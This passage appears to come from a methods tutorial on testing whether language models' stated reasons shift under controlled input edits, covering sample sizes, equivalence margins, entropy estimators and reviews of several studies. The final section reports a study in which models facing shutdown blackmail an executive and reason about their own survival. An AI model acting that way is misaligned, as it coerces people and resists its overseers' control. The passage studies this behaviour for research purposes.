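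- **Family relations.** Between 20% and 30% of the irrelevant sentences mentioned someone's parents or children, compared with 3% to 4% of the relevant ones.
- **Unusual text.** Rastogi took sentences from other articles and replaced their subjects. One control sentence consequently stated that a silent film from 1921 was a season of a Chilean football league.

Automatic checks did not catch all of this. Rastogi's check for equal length could never fail, because the program had already chosen the control sentence by the same measure. His check for other candidates' names searched for complete titles and missed partial ones. A person who reads a few dozen edited texts before the experiment would probably notice the football season. Rastogi also found that, in 17.1% of the responses he could verify, the part of the program that read the models' choices had returned an option the model had just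 rejected. Without his corrections, six of the 12 comparisons would have been significant instead of four. He concludes that the comparisons of relevant and irrelevant sentences put limits on an effect rather than establish one, which seems right.

### A design for the rental application

The employer edit changes one line of the application, so its control should change the same line by about the same amount:

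| Version | Employer line |
|---|---|
| Original | Employer: Northgate, a private hospital |
| Employer edit | Employer: Northgate, a software start-up |
| Control edit | Employer: Northgate, a medical center |

Both edits replace two words in the same place and keep the company's name. Neither mentions pay or dates. If the edited line read "a start-up founded last year", it would also imply that the applicant's time there was short, and the control would imply nothing similar. The investigator should count the tokens as well as the words and compare the probability an open model assigns to each line.

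A medical center resembles a hospital, so this control does not show what happens when the applicant's industry changes but her job remains equally secure. Replacing the hospital with a public university would test that, but the model might consider a university job more or less secure than a hospital job, in which case the edit would no longer be harmless. It is reasonable to use both kinds of control and report their results separately.

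The investigator then writes at least six wordings of the rest of the application, has someone check that they state the same facts, and makes all three versions of each. Each wording should also have its own company name and descriptions, with a different start-up and a different medical employer. Otherwise, the result could depend on the associations of a single phrase, such as "software start-up". The investigator has to finish all of this before anyone sees an explanation, because discarding control edits with large effects would make the employer edit look more important.

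Suppose that the investigator chooses low income as the reason to test, samples 50 explanations of each version, and obtains these income shares:

| Wording | Original | Control edit | Employer edit | Employer edit minus control edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.32 | −0.26 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.28 | −0.32 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.42 | −0.22 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.22 | −0.26 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.36 | −0.34 |
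| 6 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.20 | −0.34 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.30 | −0.29 |

The control edit moves the income share by up to 10 percentage points in either direction, while the employer edit lowers it by 26 to 36 points in every wording. The sign-flip test uses the last column. All six differences are negative, so only two of the 64 sign patterns give an average as far from 0, and the p-value is 0.03. The investigator needs the original version to measure how large the shifts are, but not for this test, because subtracting the control shift from the target shift cancels the original version's share.

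To look for a change in any reason, the investigator can compute the squared MMD between the original and the employer edit for each wording, subtract the squared MMD between the original and the control edit, and apply the sign-flip test to the six differences. This follows the logic of *Compared to What?* and, like that paper's method, ignores the direction of the change, so it can miss a modest shift that is consistent across wordings.

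A test of the composite null hypothesis can lead to a different conclusion from the sign-flip test. The original wordings have income shares from 0.50 to 0.70, and the employer edit's shares are all below that range, so both tests would probably find a change. But suppose a milder edit lowers the share by exactly 10 points in every wording, to between 0.40 and 0.60. With enough explanations, the sign-flip test would detect this consistent effect. The composite test would often accept the edited versions, because a harmless rewording could give an applicant the same mix of reasons. The sign-flip test is therefore suited to checking whether the employer influences the stated reason at all, and the composite test to checking whether that influence is larger than ordinary sensitivity to wording.

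If rewriting the whole application is impractical, the investigator can keep one wording and make 19 different control edits to the employer line. If the employer edit produces the largest shift of the 20, the result is significant at the 5% level, because an edit no different in kind from the controls would have a 1 in 20 chance of doing so. This result applies only to that wording, and it depends heavily on the choice of controls, since almost any change of employer would stand out against 19 changes of punctuation.

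## How many samples are needed, and how to show that a reason has not changed

In the example with six wordings, the employer edit halved the share of explanations that cited income, and 50 explanations of each version were more than enough to detect that. Detecting a smaller change takes many more explanations, and showing that an edit changed nothing takes even more.

The permutation test sets a minimum number of explanations. Even if the explanations before and after the edit have no reason in common, the p-value is 0.10 with three explanations per side, 0.029 with four and 0.008 with five (2/252). Few edits separate the reasons this completely. When the same reasons occur on both sides, the number of explanations needed depends on how much the share of each reason changes.

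### Detecting a change in one share

Let p be a reason's share before the edit and q its share after it. The number of explanations needed on each side is approximately

n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

Here z_α/2 is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and z_β is 0.84 for 80% power or 1.28 for 90%. The square bracket measures the sampling noise. For a fall in the income share from 0.6 to 0.3, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.45 / 0.09 = 39.2, so the investigator needs 40 explanations per side. Smaller changes are much more expensive:

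| Income share | Per side, 80% power | Per side, 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 → 0.3 | 40 | 53 |
| 0.6 → 0.4 | 95 | 127 |
| 0.6 → 0.5 | 385 | 515 |
| 0.6 → 0.55 | 1,531 | 2,049 |

These figures are slightly too low because Fisher's exact test is more conservative than the approximation behind the formula. It needs nearly 50 explanations per side for the first row. The judge's errors raise the number more. If they make a fall from 0.6 to 0.3 look like one from 0.62 to 0.41, as in the earlier example, the number needed per side rises from 40 to 85.

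The investigator should fix the number of samples in advance. Someone who tests after each of five equal batches and stops at the first p-value below 0.05 has a false alarm rate of about 14%.

### Why a non-significant result settles little

Suppose an investigator samples 20 explanations per side and finds no significant difference. The test would miss a drop in the income share from 0.6 to 0.5 about 90% of the time, and even a drop to 0.3 about half the time. A nonsignificant result is therefore likely both when nothing has changed and when a change affects one applicant in ten.

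Researchers often mistake a non-significant result for evidence of no effect. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and in almost all of them the conclusion rested on a non-significant result. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, call this one of the most widespread misinterpretations in the scientific literature.

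The role-playing experiment by Rauba and colleagues shows how a non-significant result can be mistaken for evidence of no change. They describe large models as stable under medical roles because none of those roles had a significant effect. But for GPT-4, the effect size was 0.25 for the medical practitioner, which was not significant, and 0.28 for the conference reviewer, which was. Effect sizes this close give little reason to think that only the reviewer role changed the answers. Rauba and colleagues are more careful when describing their method, where they say that a non-significant result means only that the test detected no shift under the chosen measure of similarity.

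### Equivalence testing

A finite sample can show that any change in a share is too small to matter, but not that the share has stayed exactly the same. The investigator first chooses a margin, Δ, which is the smallest change that would matter. The usual procedure is to run two one-sided tests, one of the hypothesis that the share fell by Δ or more and one of the hypothesis that it rose by Δ or more. If both p-values are below 0.05, the investigator can reject both hypotheses and call the shares equivalent within the margin.

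The same decision follows from a confidence interval for the change in share:

(q − p) ± 1.645 × √[(p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)) / n]

The shares count as equivalent if the whole 90% confidence interval for their difference lies between −Δ and Δ. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two one-sided tests is run at the 5% level.

With 20 explanations per side and shares near 0.6, the interval extends about 25 percentage points in each direction. Even if exactly 12 explanations cited income on each side, the data would be compatible with a rise or fall of 25 points. The number needed to show equivalence is

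n = (z_α + z_β/2)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / Δ²

where z_α is 1.645 and z_β/2 is 1.28 for 80% power. With shares of 0.6 and a margin of 10 points, this gives 8.56 × 0.48 / 0.01, or about 410 per side. The formula, which Lakens gives for standardised differences, assumes that the edit truly changes nothing. If it really lowers the share by five points, the change is within the margin but closer to its edge, and the investigator needs about 1,200 explanations per side.

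An ordinary test and an equivalence test together have four possible outcomes. These examples use a margin of 10 points:

| Per side | Observed income share | 95% interval for the change (points) | 90% interval for the change (points) | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.60 → 0.58 | −8 to 4 | −7 to 3 | Equivalent, no difference detected |
| 100 | 0.60 → 0.30 | −43 to −17 | −41 to −19 | Different, not equivalent |
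| 2,000 | 0.60 → 0.56 | −7 to −1 | −7 to −1 | Different, but equivalent |
| 20 | 0.60 → 0.55 | −36 to 26 | −31 to 21 | Undecided |

The results in the third row are compatible because the edit has an effect, but one smaller than the investigator cares about. The investigator needs to sample more explanations only in the case shown in the last row.

When there are several wordings, the interval should be calculated from how much the change varies between them. In the six-wording example, the control edit changed the income share by −4, 6, −6, −10, 4 and 4 points. The average is −1, and a 90% t-interval runs from about −6 to 4. The investigator can therefore say that the control edit changed the average income share by less than 10 points, but not that this was true for every wording.

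Three paired differences are too few to rely on, and even six are few. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a paper on when language models should use tools, reports that two conditions are equivalent within five points, based on three runs of each. With three paired differences, the 90% interval extends 1.69 standard deviations either side of the mean, so the standard deviation must be below three points for the interval to fit within that margin, and three numbers give only a very rough estimate of it. The paper says that comparing 5,000 individual test items would have been stronger, but that the link between each item's results in the two conditions had not been kept. An investigator should therefore record from the start which wording and version produced each explanation.

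To claim that none of the reasons has changed, the investigator has to show equivalence for each one. Requiring every test to succeed removes the need to correct for multiple tests, but it also lowers the overall power. Three independent tests with 80% power each would all succeed only 51% of the time.

### Choosing the margin

The margin can decide the result. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared ten pairs of language models that differed in their internal routing. Five pairs were equivalent with a margin of 0.02 on its measure of prediction error, and all ten were with a margin of 0.03. The paper also tried a margin of 0.05, which is clearly too wide, because a comparison meant to fail, with a 90% interval from 0.025 to 0.041, would have passed. The investigator can run the same check with an edit that ought to change the reason, such as doubling the applicant's income.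 If the shares before and after that edit count as equivalent, the margin is too wide.

The margin is best chosen according to how the answer will be used. The landlord's lawyer, who cares only about the most common reason, can calculate a margin from the shares. Income starts at 0.6 and job history at 0.3, so job history cannot overtake income if each share moves by less than 15 percentage points. Showing that income's share moves by less than this takes about 185 explanations for each version of the input. A researcher who wants to know whether the employer affects the stated reason at all would want a much narrower margin.

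Another natural choice of margin is the largest shift that harmless rewordings cause, but this is easy to overestimate. With 50 explanations of each version, sampling alone gives the difference between two shares a standard error of nearly 10 percentage points. The control edit's shifts of up to 10 points could therefore be sampling noise, and a margin based on them would be too wide. Estimating the effect of rewording takes several hundred explanations per wording.

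When theory and practice don't suggest a margin, Lakens proposes using the smallest effect that the available sample has enough power to rule out. This makes a study's limits explicit, but it gives smaller samples wider margins. With 20 explanations per side, the margin would be 45 points, and a fall from 12 mentions of income to 9 would count as equivalence. Lakens also describes a rule for replications, which sets the margin at the effect that the original study had a 33% chance of detecting. If an earlier study with 50 explanations per side had reported an effect of the employer, that margin would be about 15 points.

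A margin in percentage points suits common reasons better than rare ones. With a ten-point margin, a reason could count as unchanged even if the share of explanations citing the employer rose from 2% to nearly 12%. Tomek and colleagues mention a drug-testing standard that uses a ratio instead. It treats two drugs as equivalent if the 90% interval for the ratio of their average measurements lies between 0.80 and 1.25. Applying this standard to explanations would take about 230 per side if 60% cite income, and about 17,000 per side if 2% cite the employer. Whichever margin the investigator uses, they must choose it before seeing the explanations and report why they chose it.

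### Reasons that never appear

If no explanation in a sample cites the employer, the share may still be above zero. The probability that a reason with share p is missing from all n explanations is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives the largest share that is still compatible with the sample at the 95% level, which is close to 3/n:

| Explanations without the reason | Share may still be as high as |
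|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

If none of 50 explanations cites the employer before an edit and five of 50 do after it, it is too strong to say that the edit introduced a new reason, because the share citing the employer may have risen from 5% to 10%. If the judge misses some mentions, the upper limit on the share before the edit is even higher.

*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) dealt with the same difficulty when measuring how often models solve hard mathematics problems. It drew at least 16,384 samples per problem, then continued until it had ten successes or 32,768 samples. Ten occurrences give a standard error of roughly a third of the estimated share, however small the share is. If a reason appears in 2% of explanations, it takes about 500 explanations to get ten occurrences.

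The 3/n rule applies to a reason that the investigator has thought of. The combined probability of all reasons not yet seen, including those nobody has thought of, is called the missing mass. The Good–Turing estimate of it is f₁/n, where f₁ is the number of reasons that occur exactly once. Suppose 20 explanations cite low income 11 times, job history five times, debt twice, and the employer and a pet once each. The estimate is 2/20, so the next explanation has about a 10% chance of giving a reason not yet seen. The estimate depends on the judge, because an oddly worded explanation that the judge fails to match is counted as a reason that occurs once.

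### Small samples understate variety

An investigator might also count the different reasons, or calculate their semantic entropy, to find out whether an edit made them more or less varied. Both measures come out too low in small samples. McCabe and colleagues consider a model whose second most common meaning is half as frequent as the first, whose third is a third as frequent as the first, and so on. If there are more than four meanings, they expect a sample of ten to miss at least one. With five meanings, the rarest has a probability of about 9% and is missing from 40% of samples of ten.

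The usual "plug-in" estimate of entropy puts the observed shares into the formula. With n explanations and K reasons, none very rare, it is too low by roughly (K − 1)/(2n). In the rental example, which has three reasons and a true entropy of 0.90, the error is about 0.1 for 10 explanations and 0.01 for 100. An investigator who compared 100 explanations from before an edit with 10 from after it would therefore tend to see entropy fall by about 0.09 even if nothing had changed. The simplest protection is to use the same number of explanations before and after the edit. If the numbers already differ, the investigator can draw many random subsets of the larger set, each the size of the smaller set, and average their entropies.

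Several estimators try to remove the error. The Chao–Shen estimator first multiplies each observed share p̂ by the estimated coverage C = 1 − f₁/n, which sets some probability aside for unseen reasons. It then divides each term by the probability that a reason with that share appears in the sample at all:

H = −Σ Cp̂ log(Cp̂) / [1 − (1 − Cp̂)^n]

McCabe and colleagues replace C with k, the number of meanings observed, divided by an estimate of the total number of meanings. They use the larger of two estimates. The first is the Good–Turing estimate, kn/(n − f₁), which is 5.6 for the 20 explanations above. It treats unseen meanings as about as common as the seen ones, so it can be too low when the unseen ones are rare. The second comes from a graph that links answers by how strongly they entail each other, and is roughly the number of separate clusters. If every answer has a different meaning,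 the first formula would divide by zero, so they use only the second estimate.

This hybrid was tested on five models and four sets of questions by comparing estimates from 10 answers with the entropy calculated from 100 answers. The hybrid had the lowest mean squared error in all 20 combinations, between 31% and 64% below the plug-in method's. The reference value also tends to be too low, since even 100 answers can miss meanings. On three questions, the hybrid's estimate was at least ten times too high because a very rare meaning happened to appear among the first ten answers.

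*SENECA* (McCabe and Huang, 2026) offers an alternative to the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass. If each reason's share p is known, the expected missing mass after n samples is Σ p(1 − p)^n. SENECA starts from a guess m, scales the observed shares by 1 − m, divides m equally among an estimated number of unseen reasons, and applies the formula to these shares. Its estimate is the value of m for which the result equals m. Suppose 10 explanations cite income six times, job history three times and another reason once. If the estimated number of unseen reasons is one, SENECA gives a missing mass of 0.08, compared with 0.10 from Good–Turing.

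In their simulations, McCabe and Huang drew samples of ten from 72 known distributions. The table shows the range of the root-mean-square error over eight families of distribution:

| Estimator | 2 to 10 categories | 20 to 50 categories |
|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | 0.33–0.37 | 0.81–1.39 |
| James–Stein | 0.26–0.32 | 0.67–1.35 |
| Chao–Shen | 0.25–0.33 | 0.57–0.74 |
| SENECA | 0.25–0.33 | 0.49–0.60 |

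SENECA's advantage is in the right-hand column. A rental application probably has fewer than ten reasons, and with so few, the corrected estimators are almost equally good. McCabe and Huang themselves suggest James–Stein, which pulls the observed shares toward equality, when there are known to be few categories. When they used entropy to spot language models' wrong answers, SENECA and four of the other estimators scored within 0.001 of one another, all slightly above the plug-in method.

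No correction makes up for a small sample. In the example with counts of six, three and one, the plug-in method gives 0.90, which is correct if there are only three reasons, while Chao–Shen gives 1.06 because it counts the single mention as evidence of further reasons. McCabe and Huang point out that no unbiased estimator of entropy exists in general. Liu (2025) proves in *A statistically consistent measure of Semantic Variability using Language Models* that one estimate approaches the true entropy as the number of texts grows, even if the judge makes random errors. But the guaranteed limit on its error is wider when there are more meanings or when the rarest meaning is rarer.

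### Many applications

An investigator who repeats the employer edit on 20 different applications, and tests each at the 5% level, has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm if the edit never matters. The Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold for each test to 0.05/20 = 0.0025. With five explanations per side, the smallest possible p-value is above that threshold, and with six it is just below (2/924 = 0.0022). For 100 applications, the threshold falls to 0.0005. Reaching it takes at least 1,999 shuffles, since the smallest possible p-value with 999 is 0.001.

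Testing more applications moderately increases the number of explanations needed for each one. Rauba and colleagues point out that only the first z-value in the sample-size formula changes. Detecting a fall from 0.6 to 0.3 takes 40 explanations per side when testing one application, 75 per side for each of 20 applications, and 94 per side for each of 100.

Less strict corrections are available if a few false alarms are acceptable. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is designed to keep the expected proportion of false alarms among the reported changes below 5%. It sorts the m p-values, finds the largest i for which the i-th smallest is at most 0.05 × i/m, and reports the i smallest. Suppose there are 20 applications, the four smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.006 and 0.012, and the rest are above 0.05. Bonferroni reports one change, while Benjamini–Hochberg reports three.

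One pooled test is better than 20 separate ones for deciding whether the edit matters in general. Gao and colleagues pooled their 25 passages by setting the similarity of texts that continue different passages to zero, so that squared MMD becomes the average of the separate distances for each passage. For a single share, the investigator can instead average the changes across applications. If the edit affects all of them alike, the 385 explanations per side needed to detect a fall from 0.6 to 0.5 could then come from 39 applications, with ten per side from each. But if the income share rises by 20 points in half the applications and falls by 20 in the others, the average change is zero, while squared MMD still shows a change.

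Pooling also makes narrow equivalence margins practical. A margin of five percentage points requires about 1,640 explanations per side, or 41 for each of 40 applications. The result would again apply only to the average application, and the interval has to account for any variation in the effect between applications.

How to divide a budget depends on the claim. A claim about one applicant needs all the explanations to come from her application. For a claim about applications in general, it depends on how much the edit's effect varies between them and on what each new application costs. Let σ be the standard deviation of the true effect across applications, v = p(1 − p) + q(1 − q), and c the cost of preparing one more application, measured in pairs of explanations (one before the edit and one after). For a fixed budget, the most precise estimate comes from sampling

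R = √(cv/σ²)

explanations per side from each application. With v = 0.45, σ = 0.1 and a preparation cost equal to 20 pairs, R is 30. If the effect varies twice as much, R falls to 15, and the investigator should spend the savings on more applications. If preparation costs almost nothing, one explanation per side is enough.

The investigator can also decide where to sample next as results come in. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) tested a rule of this kind on four sets of prompts. Once the number of samples equaled the number of prompts, the rule had sampled every prompt in one set but only 26% in another, and its estimates for the unsampled prompts came entirely from prior assumptions. It is therefore sensible to sample every application a few times before concentrating on any. If early results determine which applications are sampled further, the final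 test should use only new explanations, because applications stand out early partly by chance.

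## What a detected change in the stated reason shows

Suppose that an edit to the employer lowers the share of explanations citing low income by more than resampling or a control edit can account for. In the examples so far, the model refused the rental application every time, so every explanation was about a refusal. If the edit also changes some of the answers, the fall is harder to interpret, because a model that approves an application has no reason to cite low income.

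### Separating changed answers from changed reasons

Let P(a) be the probability that the model gives answer a, and P(r | a) the share of its explanations of that answer that cite reason r. The overall share of r is a mixture over the answers:

P(r) = Σ P(a) × P(r | a)

Suppose that the model refuses the unedited application 90% of the time, that 60% of those refusals cite low income, and that approvals never do. The overall income share is then 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. An edit can affect it in several ways:

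| | Refusal rate | Income share among refusals | Income share overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.54 |
| Only the answers change | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| Only the reasons change | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Both change and cancel out | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.54 |
| Both fall | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 |

If only the answers change, the share of all explanations that cite low income falls from 54% to 30%. With 100 explanations for each version of the input, a chi-squared test would give a p-value of about 0.0006, even though rejected applicants are as likely as before to be told that their income is too low. A change in the reasons alone can produce the same fall. If rejections become less common but cite low income more often, the overall share can stay at 54% although both the answers and the reasons have changed.

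The most informative remedy is to report both parts. The change in the overall income share equals

(change in refusal rate) × (average income share among refusals) + (average refusal rate) × (change in income share among refusals)

In the last row of the table, the answers contribute −0.4 × 0.45 = −0.18 and the reasons contribute 0.7 × −0.3 = −0.21, which add up to the total fall of 0.39. Using the averages as weights is a convention, and other weights would split the same total differently. The main drawback is the amount of sampling required. Detecting a fall in the income share from 0.6 to 0.3 takes about 40 refusals from before the edit and 40 from after. If the model refuses half the time after the edit, the investigator needs about 80 explanations to collect 40 refusals, and if it refuses 10% of the time, about 400. If the model always approves after the edit, there are no refusals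 to compare.

A simpler remedy is to compare only the refusals, but the edit may change which kinds of runs end in refusal. Suppose that out of 100 runs before an edit, 54 refuse because of income, 36 refuse because of job history and 10 approve. The edit names a safer employer, which turns 30 of the job-history refusals and 10 of the income refusals into approvals. Of the 50 remaining refusals, 44 cite income. The income share among refusals has risen from 60% to 88%, although no run has switched from job history to income. The landlord's lawyer can use the 88%, since it describes what rejected applicants will read, but it does not show that the model now gives more weight to income. The same selection affects the second part of the split above, but the split also reports the fall in refusals, so readers can see that the group being compared has changed.

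The investigator can also assign the answer by telling the model that the application was refused and asking why. Every explanation is then about a refusal, so none has to be discarded. However, the model may be explaining a decision it would not have made. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (Veldanda, 2026) used this design to test whether models explain the same decision differently for different groups. Five models explained decisions in 80 scenarios about hiring, medical triage, credit and law, each with two versions that differed only in a demographic detail such as a name. Both versions had the same decision, so any differences between the explanations can't be due to different decisions. But Veldanda also had the models justify the opposite decision in the same scenarios, which shows that a model's justification of an assigned answer may have little to do with the answer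 it would choose.

Veldanda's study had few safeguards against noise. Each prompt produced one explanation at temperature 0, with no resampling baseline and no control edit. The main test was whether the absolute difference between two explanations, in length or tone for example, was above zero. With 400 pairs, the usual large-sample version of this test gives a p-value of about 10^−67 if every difference is above zero, however small. The reported p-values, all below 10^−62, therefore show little more than that two explanations rarely had exactly the same score. The signed differences are more informative. Four of 25 were significant at the 5% level, where chance alone would produce about one. In one of the four, explanations for women were 17 words longer on average than those for men.

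### Answers and reasons need separate baselines

Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, measured changes in answers and explanations separately. They gave six models 150 medical exam questions, both as written and with each of six openings that stated a race and sex, such as "A 45-year-old Black male presents with". The answer differed from the answer to the original question in 1,097 of 5,400 comparisons (20.3%). They also calculated explanation drift, defined as 1 minus the average cosine similarity between all pairs of a question's seven explanations.

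This drift score also compares explanations of different answers, so part of it reflects the changed answers. OpenBioLLM 8B changed its answers most and had the highest drift (0.46), while MedGemma 27B changed its answers least and had the lowest drift (0.17). But the score can also be high when the answers agree. In one of the paper's examples, MedGemma gave the same answer to all seven versions and the drift was 0.22. In another, four of the six openings changed its answer and the drift was 0.26. Only six of the 21 pairs used for each score include the original question, so the score mostly compares the edited versions with one another.

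The study reports no resampling baseline for either measure. The models ran at a temperature of 0.7, and the records include ten runs per question, but the paper does not report how often answers or explanations differed between runs of the same question. Nor did it use a neutral opening as a control edit, which would have been useful because the fixed age sometimes garbled the case. One version introduced the patient as a 45-year-old white man and then, in the same sentence, as a 25-year-old woman. The 20.3% therefore combines any effect of race and sex with noise and with confusing text, in unknown proportions. (The rates for the separate models average 36.0%, although each model accounts for the same number of comparisons. All six rates are whole numbers out of 150, so they may count questions instead of comparisons.)

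Stated reasons need their own baseline because they can vary more than answers do, even when the problem is unchanged. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had four families of models, each with and without extended reasoning, choose between two options and name the attribute that mattered most. For example, a model might choose between two drugs rated low, medium or high for efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. They presented each problem in four layouts and sampled three responses to each. Two responses to the same problem agreed on the choice 73.3% of the time, but on the attribute only 62.4% of the time. If an investigator edited such a problem and 35% of the stated reasons changed, that would look like an effect compared with the 26.7% of pairs that differed in choice, but it is less than the 37.6% that differed in attribute without any edit.

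### Four combinations

With suitable baselines for both, an edit has four possible outcomes. In this table, a changed reason means that the reason shares have changed among explanations of the same answer:

| | Reasons stay the same | Reasons change |
|---|---|---|
| Answers stay the same | The employer may not matter, or its effect may be hidden | The basis of the refusal may have changed, or only its justification |
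| Answers change | The employer matters, and the explanations may omit it | The explanations may report a new basis, or merely fit the new answers |

If neither changes, explanations that omit the employer have passed a test, but it may have been an easy one. Suppose that a safer employer halves the odds of refusal. If the model refuses half the time, the refusal rate falls to 33%. If it refuses 99.9% of the time, the rate falls only to 99.8%, a change too small to notice. The employer's effect can also be hidden when another reason is enough for a refusal, as with the family whose assets and home each disqualified it from public housing. Applications on which the model is undecided therefore work better as tests. Macar and colleagues used such applications in their résumé study, where the model recommended an interview in 46.3% of runs on average.

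In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) give an example in which a model's answers change but its explanations omit the factor that changed them. They asked GPT-3.5 whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified to be a nurse. Out of 100 responses, 74 chose the woman. They then swapped the candidates' genders, changing nothing else, and 70 responses chose the 54-year-old, who was now a woman. None of the 200 explanations cited gender. The share citing the candidates' traits and skills barely changed (85% and 83%), and the share citing age rose from 62% to 72%, which could be chance.

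However, the label "age" hides a change in the explanations. One response chose the 26-year-old because she might have more energy and stamina, and another chose the 54-year-old because of her experience. Both explanations count as citing age, although they treat it in opposite ways. Separate labels for youth and experience might have shown the reasons changing along with the answers. Matton and colleagues also discarded responses that chose neither candidate, so if the swap affected how often that happened, the two sets of 100 would contain different kinds of response.

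An explanation can leave out a factor that matters and still cite a true reason. A safer employer might lead the model to approve a low-income applicant in some runs, while it still refuses in the others because of income. The explanations for those refusals would be incomplete, which matters to an applicant who wants to know what else could have changed the result.

When an edit changes the stated reason but not the answer, as in the original rental example, the basis for the refusal may have changed too. With a start-up as the employer, the model may give less weight to the applicant's income and more to her short job history. But it may also refuse on the same basis as before and only justify the refusal differently. Raising the applicant's income in both versions can help distinguish these possibilities. If the explanations are accurate, this should turn more refusals into approvals when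 the employer is a hospital than when it is a start-up. For example, if 50% of refusals changed for the hospital and 20% for the start-up, that would support the explanations, while 50% for both would count against them. If no refusals change in either version, the test shows little, because each refusal may have another sufficient reason.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tests a similar kind of prediction. It finds that explanations help both people and language models predict how a model will answer edited questions, though the size of the benefit depends on how the edits are made. Researchers can also ask a model which edit would change its decision. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), larger models were better at proposing edits that did so. Guiding the models with rationales made their edits more convincing,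 in that they were smaller and closer to human reasoning, but less likely to change the decision.

Freedman and Toni also used further edits to compare the stated reason with the apparent one. They fitted a formula to each model's earlier choices to infer which attribute drove each new choice. The model's stated reason named the same attribute in 61.0% of cases. In 314 cases where the two differed, removing the inferred attribute changed the choice 59.2% of the time, compared with 36.0% for the stated one. Some of these changes must be noise, since repeated responses often disagreed on the choice even without an edit, but noise is unlikely to explain the gap between the two rates. Mismatches were more common when the choice was close. The stated and inferred attributes differed in 42.0% of cases when the two strongest attributes had similar weight, but in only 11.0% when one clearly dominated.

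Explanations can also cite a factor that barely affects the answers. Matton and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet which of two people had been trying to buy drugs, a Black man fidgeting with his pockets or a White woman asking about prices. The model nearly always declined to answer, and 54% of its explanations gave the people's race and gender as a reason for declining. But it declined just as often when the question no longer mentioned race or gender. Both versions of the question lacked enough evidence for an answer, which is a sufficient reason to decline by itself, so this result doesn't prove that the cited reason was false.

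When the answer and the stated reason both change, the new reason may not have caused the new answer, because a new answer needs a new explanation whatever caused it. In the clinical study, the garbled opening about a 45-year-old white man changed MedGemma's answer to a question about double vision, and an automated judge flagged the new explanation as reflecting a stereotype about men and tumors. But the explanation had to change once the diagnosis did, and the contradictory description of the patient could have caused both changes. Any explanation that mentioned the inserted words would pass the counterfactual test. Checking whether the reasons also changed in the runs that kept the original answer is more informative, although these may be a different kind of run.

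### Comparing effects on answers with mentions in explanations

The nursing example illustrates a general method. For each detail of a question, Matton and colleagues measure its effect on the answers as the average of

KL(answers after the edit, answers before the edit)

over the edits that change or remove that detail. In the nursing example, the divergence is 0.70 × log(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 × log(0.30/0.74), or about 0.42. They then measure what share of explanations imply that the detail influenced the answer. The faithfulness score is the correlation between these two numbers across the details, so it is high when explanations mostly cite the details with the largest effects.

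They applied this to 30 questions from a test of social bias and 30 medical exam questions. One medical question asks about the long-term treatment of a young woman who has collapsed and refuses to eat. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the results included these:

| Detail | Effect on answers | Share of explanations citing it |
|---|---|---|
| Mental status on arrival | 0.32 | 0% |
| Refusal of further treatment | 0.10 | 96% |
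| Vital signs on arrival | 0.07 | 100% |

These separate numbers are more useful than the correlation, which can be high even when explanations omit something important. When GPT-3.5 was asked which of two men, one rich and one low-income, was incompetent, the correlation was 0.72, even though the men's wealth had an effect of 0.28 and only 2% of the explanations mentioned it.

To limit noise, Matton and colleagues sampled 50 responses to each version of a question at a temperature of 0.7. They also used a statistical model that pools information across questions, assuming that similar details have effects of similar size. On the social-bias questions, the scores were 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude and 0.56 for GPT-4o. But the 90% intervals overlap heavily (0.42 to 1.00 for GPT-3.5 and 0.24 to 0.86 for GPT-4o), so the ranking is uncertain. As a check, they tested the models on five questions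 with a clear answer, where models should have little need to rationalise, and all three scored 0.95.

The method has no control edits, so the measured effects include any effect of the rewording itself. The effects of details of time and place, which were 0.05 or less in most of the questions that the paper works through, give a rough idea of how large that might be. But in a question about who was acting calmly after a party, the timing had an effect of 0.40 on Claude's answers, about twice the effect of what the two people were doing (0.19). Claude may have relied on the timing, or it may have been unusually sensitive to any edit of that question, and only a control edit could distinguish the two.

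The method also does not detect a changed reason. The definition covers explanations of both the original and the edited questions, but Matton and colleagues scored only the explanations of the originals. They read some explanations of questions with swapped details and found that these usually cited the same things as the explanations of the originals. An investigator who already has explanations from before and after an edit can score both sets to see whether the reasons change when the answers do.

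### Removing the stated reason itself

Macar and colleagues tested whether a stated reason affects what a model does by removing it from the model's reasoning. This test requires the model to write its reasoning before it acts, since an explanation requested afterward cannot have affected what the model did. In their scenario, a model that handles a company's email learns that an executive is about to shut the model down and that he is having an affair. Models sometimes blackmail him, and their reasoning may include statements such as "My primary goal is survival."

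Macar and colleagues collected 20 pieces of reasoning that ended in blackmail from each of four models. From the position of each sentence, they sampled 100 new continuations at a temperature of 0.7 and measured how much the outcomes changed when the sentence was gone. Because a model often restates a removed idea later, they resampled until nothing similar reappeared. With this repeated resampling, sentences that set out a plan had more effect and statements about self-preservation had almost none (a divergence of roughly 0.001 to 0.003), whereas without it every kind of sentence seemed about equally important. The self-preservation statements also stopped reappearing after only one to four rounds of resampling.

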